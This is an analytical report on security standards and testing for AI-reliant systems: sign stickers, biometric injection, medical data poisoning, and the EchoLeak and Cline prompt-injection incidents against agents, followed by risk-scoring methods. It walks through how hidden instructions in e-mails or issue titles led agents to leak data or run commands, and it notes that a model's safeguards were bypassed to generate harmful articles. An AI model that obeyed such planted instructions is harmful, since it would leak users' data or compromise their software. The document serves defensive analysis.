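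It makes most sense to treat stickers placed on a road sign to mislead a vehicle as a security threat rather than a safety issue, because somebody chooses the pattern in order to cause a failure. The classification isn't obvious, since the attacker doesn't break into anything and Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which the stickers never touch. However, the regulation's annex of threats includes manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, with the example of using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. An altered sign similarly manipulates the information that a camera collects.

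The usual security measures are little help against stickers on road signs. The annex's remedy for this kind of tampering is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but an attacker can put a sticker on a sign from a public pavement, without access to the vehicle's systems. Better training data, a second source of information or a memory for signs would be more useful. Choosing among these is largely a job for safety engineers, who treat a misread sign as a wrong output whether the cause is a sticker, mud or snow.

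Safety engineers normally ask how often a dangerous condition will occur, while an attacker looks for the worst one. A classifier could read thousands of dirty signs correctly, just as the linear classifier withstood random noise, and still fail on one computed pattern. So the security team has to supply realistic attacks, and the safety team has to make the car behave acceptably when those attacks succeed. If a manufacturer gives each standard to a separate department, each department may assume the other is dealing with road signs.

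### Photos and masks

A bank that opens accounts online may ask a new customer for a picture of an identity card and a short video of their face. In a presentation attack, a criminal with a stolen card wears a mask in front of the camera or holds up something such as a photo or screen showing the victim's face. In an injection attack, the criminal replaces the camera's video with a false one.

The ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover presentation attacks, and Part 3 explains how to test products and report the results. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the product accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. A laboratory calculates the APCER separately for each "species" of fake, which is a group of fakes made in the same way from different people's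 features.

Suppose a laboratory tests a product with 150 photos and 150 masks, and the product accepts 3 of the photos and 30 of the masks.

| Species | Attacks | Accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Masks | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Pooled | 300 | 33 | 11% |

The pooled figure of 11% describes neither kind of attack. A criminal who knows that masks work better will use a mask and get through one time in five. The pooled figure also depends on how many fakes of each kind the laboratory tries. If the laboratory used 250 photos and 50 masks, the same rates would give 5 and 10 acceptances, and the pooled figure would fall to 5% although the product had not improved. Reporting each species separately, and judging the product by the one accepted most often, prevents this.

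The rate at which a product rejects genuine users is just as necessary, because a product that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports both measures, although the laboratory tested injection attacks. The product accepted none of the attacks and rejected 1.3% of genuine presentations. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 honest applicants would turn away 1,300 at the first attempt.

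ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't set a pass mark, so certification schemes and buyers have to choose one. They can still compare products by the same measures.

### A video that never came from the camera

In an injection attack on a biometric system, the attacker replaces the face video, fingerprint or other sample after the capture device has recorded it and before the software extracts its features. Testing a product by presenting photos and masks to the camera gives no evidence about its resistance to injection. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), explains that the first part of ISO/IEC 30107 describes nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, but the series covers only attacks presented to the sensor. The CEN specification covers injection attacks.

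Good defences against presentation attacks may have made injection more common. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, says that the best products easily recognise a video on a screen, which encourages attackers to bypass the camera. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, another testing laboratory, says in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* that injection is probably slightly harder to start but much easier to scale up. Both men work for companies that benefit from demand for tests, but the point about scale is convincing because software can repeat an injection many times, while a criminal has to hold up a mask for every attempt.

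*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 25456, divides an injection attack into a method and an instrument. The method is how the attacker gets a false sample into the system, such as with a program that imitates a webcam or one that intercepts the video between the camera and the app. The instrument is the false sample itself, such as an old recording or a deepfake (an AI-made video of the victim's face).

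Each part needs its own defences. To stop the method, a developer can look for imitation cameras or use cryptography to protect the channel from the capture device. To detect the instrument, the product can look for blurring around the mouth or ask the user to do something unpredictable. Looking only for deepfakes would miss some attacks. Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* reports that attackers can inject genuine footage of people filmed without their knowledge. Deepfakes can also reach the system through the camera, and ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* is a separate project on testing defences against them.

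If the product asks users to turn their heads in one of 100 possible sequences, a criminal with one prepared video has a 1% chance of matching the request. But in 50 attempts, the chance of matching at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The product therefore also needs a limit on attempts, and ISO/IEC mentions counters among the possible defences. A live deepfake could follow any sequence, though ISO/IEC expects it to contain more detectable defects than a video prepared in advance.

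The draft's test differs from the one for photos and masks. The evaluator tries at least ten types of attack, each combining a method with a kind of instrument. An attack that succeeds once reveals a vulnerability, and the evaluator must repeat it at least once to show that it can be exploited. This takes fewer attempts than measuring an error rate, which is reasonable for software that may behave the same way every time. The evaluator then scores the effort each attack requires and ignores attacks that are too difficult for the level under test. The draft also limits how many genuine users the product may reject, and gives 15% as an example of too many.

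Existing security standards didn't fill the gap. ISO/IEC 19792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the general standard for evaluating biometric security, leaves out requirements on databases and communication channels, and people who check communication channels don't normally need to recognise deepfakes. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, ISO therefore formed a joint group from its information security and biometrics subcommittees.

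Neither document is yet a settled standard. CEN published its specification in November 2024 for a provisional period of three years, and in late 2026 its members have to comment on whether it can become a full European Standard. The status page for ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed the international text as a working draft in June 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) mentions plans to publish it in 2027, while Allgrove estimated in February 2026 that it would take almost two more years.

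Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* lists several products that laboratories have already tested against the European specification. One vendor, Veridas, says that European rules on remote identity checks now require such a test, and that financial institutions will have to comply with a new anti-money-laundering framework from 10 July 2027. Veridas has just passed the test, so it has an interest in emphasising the deadline.

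### Why biometrics was easier to standardise than driving

A face check has to determine whether a live, genuine person is in front of the camera. A mask that looks like the victim is a plausible threat to every product, even though the products may work quite differently inside. A laboratory can therefore present the same masks to all of them and count how many each accepts, without knowing anything about the models.

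Doctored signs don't transfer from one car to another nearly as well. In tests by Wang and colleagues, stickers that hid a stop sign from one car every time never hid it from the other car that recognised stop signs. If a committee chose a fixed set of stickers, the results might mostly show how closely each car's recognition model resembled the one the stickers were designed for. The committee could instead require testers to design new stickers for each car, but two laboratories might then produce stickers of different quality and reach different verdicts.

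Success is also harder to define for an attack on a car. Eykholt and colleagues counted misread frames, and noted that no standard method existed for testing physical attacks. Seven years later, Wang and colleagues counted what the car displayed to the driver, and devised a new measure because frame counts could be very misleading. Neither team tested whether a car drove through a stop sign, which also depends on the driver, the brakes and the other traffic.

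Light is also harder to keep constant in road tests than in laboratory tests of face recognition. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs with each sign. They calculated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the daylight would change completely.

These advantages apply more to photos and masks than to biometrics in general. The methods for injecting a video depend on the phone or computer, its operating system and the app, and attackers can develop new ones whenever the software changes. ISO/IEC's draft therefore sets a minimum of ten attack types but lets evaluators choose them based on experience, so two competent laboratories could test the same product with different attacks.

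## Attacks through records and text in medicine and language-model agents

Many medical and office systems read web pages, stored scans, e-mails and documents, so anyone who can write or alter one of these can change the model's input directly. An attacker who alters a road sign, by contrast, needs the change to still work after a camera captures it. How easily an attacker can tamper with these sources varies, since anyone can publish a web page about vaccines but few people can alter a patient's scan.

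### False medical articles in the training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use to train language models. They first sorted its 22 parts by how easily an outsider could add false text if someone collected the same material today. They judged seven vulnerable, including Common Crawl, which holds raw pages from the open web. Most of The Pile's medical terms come from PubMed, the US government's library of medical research, but Common Crawl also supplies a significant share.

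Alber and colleagues got GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to write realistic articles containing harmful medical advice, despite the model's safeguards. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100. The researchers think such safeguards rely too much on detecting alarming words, which a dangerous article about a drug need not contain.

They then trained models from scratch, replacing some of the normal text with these articles. The first models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of their training text. Later models had 4 billion parameters and trained on about 105 billion tokens, with far less of the false text. People read hundreds of passages that the models wrote about medical terms and judged whether each one was harmful.

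The smallest dose with a significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* cites the paper's finding that 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The increase is modest, but the attack would cost only a few dollars.

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, but their trigger rarely appeared in clean text, whereas a model trained on false articles about vaccines is also trained on many accurate ones. The number of documents needed may therefore depend on how much has been written about the subject. If so, a rarely mentioned drug would be an easier target than a common disease, but Alber and colleagues' results don't show whether this is the case.

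The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard tests, including multiple-choice questions from medical exams. This isn't very surprising, since an exam covers all of medicine and the attack targeted only a few subjects. The models were also small and hadn't been trained as assistants, so they may have been too weak at medical exams for the poison to lower their scores much. But a developer who relied on these tests would have released the poisoned model.

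Like Souly and colleagues, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a real attacker could get it there.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues' proposed defence examines a model's answers, so nobody has to find the poisoned articles. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". Their graph, BIOS, contained 416,302 triplets about 21,706 concepts.

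GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each one as a triplet. A smaller model then finds the closest matching concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The claim passes if the graph contains the resulting triplet; otherwise, the system flags it as potentially harmful. For a negative claim, such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", the system reverses the verdict, because the graph mostly records what is true.

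The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 85.7%.

Alber and colleagues also report that 78.1% of the check's verdicts were correct. Together, the three percentages imply that about 715 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful and 285 were harmless. The check would catch about 657 of the harmful passages and wrongly flag about 161 of the harmless ones, or 56%.

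Most answers from a medical assistant should be harmless. If 100 in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would give 92 correct warnings and roughly 500 false ones, so only about 15% of warnings would be right. A doctor who saw warnings on more than half of all answers would soon ignore them. The check may be more useful for deciding which answers a reviewer should read first.

A graph also needs to cover the right facts. When the researchers used UMLS, a large government collection of medical vocabulary, it covered only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships. For instance, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Any such graph will also lack correct claims about new treatments until somebody adds them.

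Software compiled BIOS from PubMed articles. Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether an attacker could use a language model to corrupt graphs built from medical literature in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*. If so, a false paper could affect both the model and the graph used to check it, although getting one into PubMed should be harder than publishing a web page.

Other remedies did not significantly reduce the harmful output: telling the model to follow the best medical evidence, giving it a relevant PubMed abstract with each question, and retraining it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The researchers caution that models trained to follow instructions might benefit more.

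### Altered scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues trained a neural network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. After the researchers told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. The altered scans also fooled a model that screens for lung cancer.

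The altered scans also deceive people, so this attack works even if the hospital doesn't use AI. It is a domain-specific attack on ordinary data, like false meter readings in a power grid, and ordinary security can do a lot against it. The scan is genuine when it leaves the scanner, so a digital signature added there would reveal any later change, but a signature would not help against an article that was false from the start.

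The two attacks also suit different attackers. Poisoning web text might suit someone who wants to mislead thousands of strangers, such as a seller of a useless drug or an anti-vaccine campaigner. It requires no access to a hospital, but the attacker can't choose the victims, may wait months for a developer to collect the text, and may never find out whether it worked. Tampering with a scan lets the attacker choose the patient, and Mirsky and colleagues suggest motives such as insurance fraud and stopping a political candidate.

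The hard part for an attacker is getting access to the scan. The researchers intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network, in a test the hospital had agreed to, but they needed physical access to install a device. A dishonest clinic would already have access to its own scans. If an insurer used a model to approve operations, the clinic could alter the scans before signing them, and might need only small changes to fool the model.

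Both studies are demonstrations, so they show what an attacker could do and not how often anyone does it.

### What US rules ask of device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. Since Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, security has been an explicit part of that review for "cyber devices". The American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) summarises these as devices that include software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

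The manufacturer of a cyber device must submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after the sale, and must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. It must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. When someone compromises a library, as happened with LiteLLM, the manufacturer can use the list to quickly identify which devices contain it.

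The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains what to include in an application. It replaced a version from June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the changes as minor and intended to match a new quality management rule. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* notes that the guidance does not mandate specific technical measures. Like the UN's vehicle regulation, the guidance leaves manufacturers to choose and justify their protections.

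Section 524B is binding, unlike guidance. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns that manufacturers with poor security also face a growing risk of enforcement under fraud laws such as the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money.

In January 2025, the FDA published separate draft guidance for devices that use AI. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, but finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

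The draft, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), gives seven examples of risks that an attacker could cause or increase:

- data poisoning
- model inversion or stealing, meaning that the attacker infers details of a model or copies it
- evasion
- leakage of training data or patients' data
- overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it handles new patients badly
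- bias
- performance drift, in which a model gets worse as its inputs change

The last three often happen without an attacker. For example, a model may get worse because the hospital buys a new scanner. A manufacturer therefore can't assign each risk neatly to its security team or its safety team, and carmakers have the same difficulty with misread signs.

The FDA recommends that each device undergo at least fuzz testing, which sends a program malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. Both are sensible tests for any connected device, but they would be unlikely to detect the poisoning in Alber and colleagues' models, because the poisoning did not require a break-in and the models gave harmful answers to well-formed questions.

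The draft's suggested controls address these attacks more directly. Against poisoning, it recommends validating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, using cryptographic hashes (fingerprints that reveal changes to a file) and adversarial training. Only validation, cleaning and anomaly checks have much chance of catching an article that was already false when the developer collected it. Against evasion, the draft recommends adversarial training and strict input checks, and asks manufacturers to explain how they handle any resulting loss of accuracy.

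A manufacturer can only clean data it has. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that many generative devices use another company's general-purpose model, and that the device manufacturer has little information about how that company trained it. A patient who asks an ordinary chatbot about vaccines may not be using a medical device, in which case none of these rules apply.

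Prompt injection is not among the seven examples, although the list isn't meant to be complete. The omission would be serious for a device that reads referral letters or patient messages. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 and plans to draft guidance. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper covers agents but sets no requirements.

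The paper suggests assessing devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. A manufacturer would first test a device's knowledge and behaviour on benchmarks, then confirm its performance under real or realistic clinical conditions. Poisoning left the models' scores unchanged, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the first stage. The second stage might also miss a narrow attack, unless the clinical cases happened to include the poisoned subject.

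### Patching an approved device

Section 524B requires manufacturers to fix known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. But regulators also need to know that a device still works after a change. With ordinary software, manufacturers can usually meet both aims. If a scan viewer contains a vulnerable library, the manufacturer can replace the library and check that the viewer behaves as before. Some device changes don't require a new FDA application.

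The effects of patching a model are harder to confine. If the manufacturer of a device that detects lung tumours discovers that a hospital supplied falsely labelled scans, removing them and retraining the model could change its answers for any patient. The manufacturer therefore has to test the model's medical performance again. Meanwhile, hospitals must either keep using a model they know is corrupted or do without it.

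A predetermined change control plan can shorten the delay. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer can submit the plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) has been final since August 2025, so manufacturers don't have to wait for the other AI guidance.

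For the tumour detector, a plan could let the manufacturer remove bad scans and retrain the model, provided the new model does at least as well on a protected set of test scans. This works best for attacks the manufacturer foresaw. If the only good defence against a new attack is a different kind of model or an additional input, the change will probably fall outside the plan and require another application.

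### One instruction in three systems

Language-model agents show even more clearly how much an attack depends on what the system is allowed to do. Suppose an attacker hides a sentence in a document, telling any AI system that reads it to collect passwords and send them to an outside address. Three systems that use the same language model read the document, and in each one the model can mistake the sentence for an instruction.

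The first system only summarises the document it is given. It also sees the user's request, but it can't open other files or send messages. Even if the model follows an attacker's instructions, it has no passwords to collect. The attacker can still influence the summary, for example by making it leave out a price increase, which could cost the user money if they sign the contract without reading it. The most useful control is therefore to link each point in the summary to the original passage.

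The second system is a mail assistant that can read its user's private messages and files. These may contain passwords, and the attacker needs only a way to get them out. The owner can require approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address, or prevent it from combining a stranger's text with private files.

David C's rule is that an agent reading a stranger's e-mail should have only the access its owner would give the stranger. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the files. This is safe, but it also prevents the assistant from using a customer's contract to answer that customer's question, which is the kind of job people buy it for.

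The third system is a coding agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer. It may not need a special tool for sending messages, because a command can do that. Commands could also delete files, install programs or alter the code that the programmer's customers will run. Asking for approval helps less here, since a programmer who has to approve hundreds of commands will probably stop reading them. It is better to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no passwords and little or no internet access.

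| System | What the injected sentence can reach | Worst likely result | Useful controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | One document | A misleading summary | Links to the original text |
| Mail assistant | Private mail and files | A leak of confidential data | Limits on recipients and on mixing sources |
| Coding agent | A computer, its passwords and its code | Theft, destruction or an attack on customers | A sandbox without passwords |

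David C says that, in the worst case, an attacker could do anything through an agent's tools that they could do with direct access to those tools. He also recommends logging tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and the failed attempts may show up in the logs. They are less likely to show up if the attacker can buy the same product and practise on it privately.

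### EchoLeak and Cline

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, which affected a system of the second kind. The system, Microsoft 365 Copilot, answers questions using a company's e-mail and documents. The attacker only had to send an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail together with confidential files. It could then put confidential information in a web address, which the employee's software loaded automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

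Copilot's harmless-looking ability to display an image from the web was enough for this attack to work, even without permission to send e-mail. The summariser in the example would have the same weakness if its window loaded images automatically, although it would have much less to leak. An assessor therefore has to consider how a system displays its answers as well as the tools on its official list.

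Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Customers didn't have to install anything, which made the fix much easier to deploy than one for a device that each hospital must update. But the fix blocked only one way of getting information out of Copilot, and the underlying model could still treat data as instructions.

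A case from February 2026 involved an agent of the third kind. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used a language-model agent to sort problem reports that people posted on GitHub. The agent could run commands, and anyone could post a report. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, showed that an attacker could put an instruction in a report's title, get the agent to run a command, and then tamper with stored files that Cline's release process reused. The attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

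Cline's developers corrected the process after Khan published his findings. Eight days later, however, someone used a stolen publishing token, probably obtained by the route Khan had described, to release an unauthorised version of Cline. This version was available for about eight hours and installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The effect was fairly mild, but the attacker could have installed a more harmful program.

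The attack closely resembles the one on Ultralytics, in which an attacker also got a command into an automated process and corrupted its stored files. The first step was different, because Cline's agent had to interpret the text before anything happened, but after that both were general supply-chain attacks. Cline's developers could have prevented most of the damage without making the model better at recognising injections, by taking ordinary measures such as storing the agent's files separately from those of the release process and properly revoking the old token.

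### Whether agents are a domain

The three systems suggest that "agent" is better understood as a type of system than as a domain, like medicine or road transport, for which specialists could write a sector standard. The systems share a flaw and some of its remedies, but the damage depends on the files and tools their owners connect. The risk is fraud for an agent that can make payments and overdoses for one that can order drugs, even if both use the same model and tool-calling software.

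The FDA's discussion paper proposes a way of assessing risk that separates these two matters. According to Mondaq, one scale measures what a device does, from giving information to acting entirely on its own, and the other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first scale would suit agents in any field, but rating the second requires medical knowledge.

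There is a reasonable case for treating coding agents as their own domain. They tend to have access to the same things (source code, passwords, build systems), and their attackers often want to get malicious code into other people's software. Specialists could write fairly detailed rules for them. However, a coding agent may work on a game one day and on insulin pump software the next. A sandbox protects the programmer's computer in both cases, but someone who understands insulin pumps still has to check the pump code.

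Many agents also let their users add tools after installation. A hospital might buy an assistant to summarise letters, have it assessed, and later connect it to the system that orders drugs. The model and its prompts would be unchanged, but a hidden sentence in a referral letter could now affect a prescription. An assessment therefore has to record which tools it covered, and the hospital needs a new assessment when it connects another tool.

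## Risk analysis as a method shared by all domains

A hospital that reassesses its letter summariser and a grid operator that reassesses its network would look for different attacks but could follow the same procedure. Bezombes and colleagues suggest this right after claiming that attacks depend on the domain, and name two standards for "specific risk assessments". ETSI TS 102 165-1 describes a method called threat, vulnerability and risk analysis (TVRA), and ISO/IEC 15408-1 is the first part of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Both standards set out what to look for and how to record it, but analysts must find the attacks themselves.

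### The ten steps of a TVRA

ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and protocols; Part 1* (2025) is mainly for products still being designed. Its method has ten steps, which analysts don't have to follow strictly in order. Suppose the hospitals that share an archive of training scans want to analyse their tumour detector.

The analysts first set the scope by deciding where the system ends and its environment begins. They may leave something out only if they justify the omission and have reasonably analyzed the wider environment. Without this rule, the group might treat the contributing hospitals as part of the environment and miss the hospital that sends false labels.

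The next two steps are to set objectives and turn them into requirements. An objective is a broad aim, such as "only correctly labelled scans reach the training set". A requirement is a detailed way of achieving it, such as "two radiologists shall confirm each label". Requirements should be testable.

In the fourth step, the analysts list the assets, which may be physical (the scanners), human (the radiologists) or logical (the scans, labels and model). They assume at first that every asset has weaknesses, then check. In the fifth step, they look for threats that could exploit those weaknesses. A weakness counts as a vulnerability only if a viable threat can exploit it. ETSI sorts threats into interception, manipulation, denial of service and repudiation. False labels are a form of manipulation, and a hospital that sends them and later denies it commits repudiation.

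In the sixth and seventh steps, the analysts estimate the likelihood and impact of each attack and multiply them to get the risk. In the eighth, they choose countermeasures, which either remove a weakness by redesigning the asset or make the weakness harder to reach. Each countermeasure is a new asset that may have weaknesses of its own, so they have to repeat the analysis with it included. For example, if the group installs a second model to spot suspicious labels, an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

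The ninth step is to compare the costs and benefits of the possible countermeasures. Analysts score the effects on implementation and on daily operation as 0, 1, 4 or 9, where 9 means unacceptable. They also consider the effects on standards, regulation and the market. In the tenth step, they write detailed requirements for the chosen countermeasures. The group should be careful about publishing the result, because a complete list of a system's weaknesses is also useful to an attacker.

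### What the revision for AI added

In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues noted that ETSI was revising the method to include AI. The revision, published in February 2025, contains little on analysing AI systems. Its annex on the subject is a single, non-binding paragraph that tells analysts to break an AI system down into assets like any other system, and to consider that its behaviour may change as it learns.

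Another annex is longer, but much of it concerns AI as a tool for attackers and analysts. It notes that a traditional program should give one expected output for each input, but an AI system may not, so small variations in its outputs could hide an attacker's changes. It also groups attacks on models by whether they make the model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. These groups correspond roughly to evasion, poisoning, and extraction or membership inference.

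The main text now also lists data poisoning under manipulation, and it lets analysts treat a fully automated attack as having very high motivation, since attacking is the software's only purpose. But backdoors get only a few lines, in the longer annex, and analysts won't learn about clean-label poisoning from this standard.

The thin treatment of AI is partly deliberate, since a general method that works shouldn't need a new edition for each technology. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Feature specific Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis* (2026) applies the method to road transport, covering an in-field test mode and security against quantum computers.

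### How the Common Criteria describe a class of product

A TVRA covers one system, usually before it is built. The Common Criteria are for evaluating finished products. Under them, a Protection Profile states the security needs of a whole class of products. It describes the threats and the conditions of use, sets objectives and requirements, and explains how the requirements address the threats. Analysts can take much of this from a TVRA. The maker of a particular product then writes a Security Target, which states what that product does and may claim conformance to the profile.

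A profile can take requirements from a catalogue, and some of these have blanks. One standard requirement is that a product must provide a certain mechanism to prove the identity of a certain entity, and the profile specifies both. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025) gives an example from a profile for optical network equipment. The wording is the same for every class of product, but people who know the equipment have to fill in the blanks.

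A profile also specifies how thoroughly an evaluator must check the product. There are seven packages of checks, called Evaluation Assurance Levels. The search for vulnerabilities has its own five-level scale, from a survey to an advanced, methodical analysis. At each level, the evaluator tries to break into the product to determine whether it withstands an attacker of a given strength. According to ISO/IEC (2022), the current edition distinguishes this attack-based approach from one based on a specification.

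The Common Criteria suit authentication well, because a tester can check whether a product lets someone in without proof of identity. The blanks in their requirements are much harder to fill in for a learned model. A protection profile for traffic-sign cameras could require that the camera "shall recognise a stop sign despite" certain alterations, but it would have to define those alterations so that two laboratories tested the same thing. For now, the Common Criteria are therefore most useful for the ordinary software and hardware around a model.

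### Attack potential

The Common Criteria measure an attacker's strength by attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. The scoring method is in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which has the same content as ISO/IEC 18045, according to Common Criteria (2025). ETSI summarises the points in the TVRA standard:

| Factor | Points |
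|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none 999 |
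| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the target and how many samples of it. "Easy" means less than a day or fewer than ten samples. "None" scores 999 points, which rules out an attack that never has enough time to succeed, such as one that takes two weeks to break a key that changes every week.

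The analyst adds up the points. A total of 0 to 9 means that an attacker with Basic attack potential can carry out the attack, 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate and 20 to 24 High. A total above 24 is Beyond High. ENISA also uses attack potential to select levels of security and assurance in its method for assessing whole sectors.

The scores below are illustrative and have not been published by ETSI or anyone else. The first attack uses stickers to keep one model of car from detecting a stop sign. The second exploits a published flaw in a model server, the program that passes requests to an AI model and returns its answers. The server is on the public internet, and its owner hasn't installed the patch.

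| Factor | Stickers, no tool available | Stickers, after someone publishes a tool | Known flaw in a model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 7 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
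| **Total** | **18** | **1** | **3** |
| **Attack potential needed** | **Moderate** | **Basic** | **Basic** |

In the first column, the attacker has to borrow a car, compute a pattern on publicly available models and try it out. The attacker uses a laptop and a printer, but equipment still gets 7 points because ETSI advises counting the work of preparing and applying machine-learning software as bespoke equipment, even if the software runs on a standard computer. In the second column, someone has published a program that prints stickers known to work on this car, so the attacker only has to put them up.

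The car is the same in both columns, but the attack goes from much harder than the server attack to slightly easier. This drop also affects certification, because ETSI matches the scores to the three assurance levels of the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high). If the stickers were the easiest attack on the camera, a score of 18 would correspond to "high", but a score of 1 would correspond only to "basic". With a score of 1, the camera would not count as resistant even to an attacker with Basic attack potential.

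### From effort to risk

The likelihood of an attack also depends on who might carry it out. A table in the TVRA standard combines an attacker's motivation and capability into a threat level, and a second table combines the threat level with the attack potential needed to give a likelihood of 1, 2 or 3. Impact is rated on the same scale, and risk is the product of the two, so it can only be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9. ETSI classes 1 and 2 as minor risks, 3 and 4 as major, and 6 and 9 as critical.

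Suppose the person most likely to put stickers on the sign is a bored vandal who is curious about the attack but has almost no skill, which gives a negligible threat level. Without a tool, the attack is very unlikely, so its likelihood is 1. If the car brakes for signs by itself, a missed stop sign could kill someone, so the impact is 3 and the risk is 1 × 3 = 3, which is major. Once the tool is available, the attack becomes possible, so the likelihood rises to 2 and the risk to 6, which is critical. If the car only displays signs to a driver who is watching the road, an analyst might rate the impact as 1, and the risk would be minor both before the tool (1) and after it (2).

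The flaw in the model server is attractive to criminals. A moderately motivated gang with modest resources is a moderate threat, which makes the attack very likely (a likelihood of 3). If the server holds patients' records, the impact is 3 and the risk is 9. If it runs a public demonstration with no private data, the impact might be 1 and the risk 3.

So the points can be similar in every domain, while the impact depends heavily on the application. Carmakers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 also rate the two separately.

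The scales are too coarse to show some improvements. Suppose the hospital takes its server off the public internet, and the analyst changes the window of opportunity from unlimited to difficult. The total rises from 3 to 13 and the attack becomes "likely" instead of "very likely", but both ratings have the value 3, so the risk is still 9. The attack is now considerably harder, but a manager who looks only at the final number would think the change had achieved nothing.

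Multiplying the scores also puts very different risks on the same level. An unlikely attack that could kill someone (1 × 3) and a likely attack that causes a small nuisance (3 × 1) are both rated "major", though few people would treat them alike. The product is a rough way to sort a long list, but a risk of 6 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a risk of 3.

### Scoring attacks on AI

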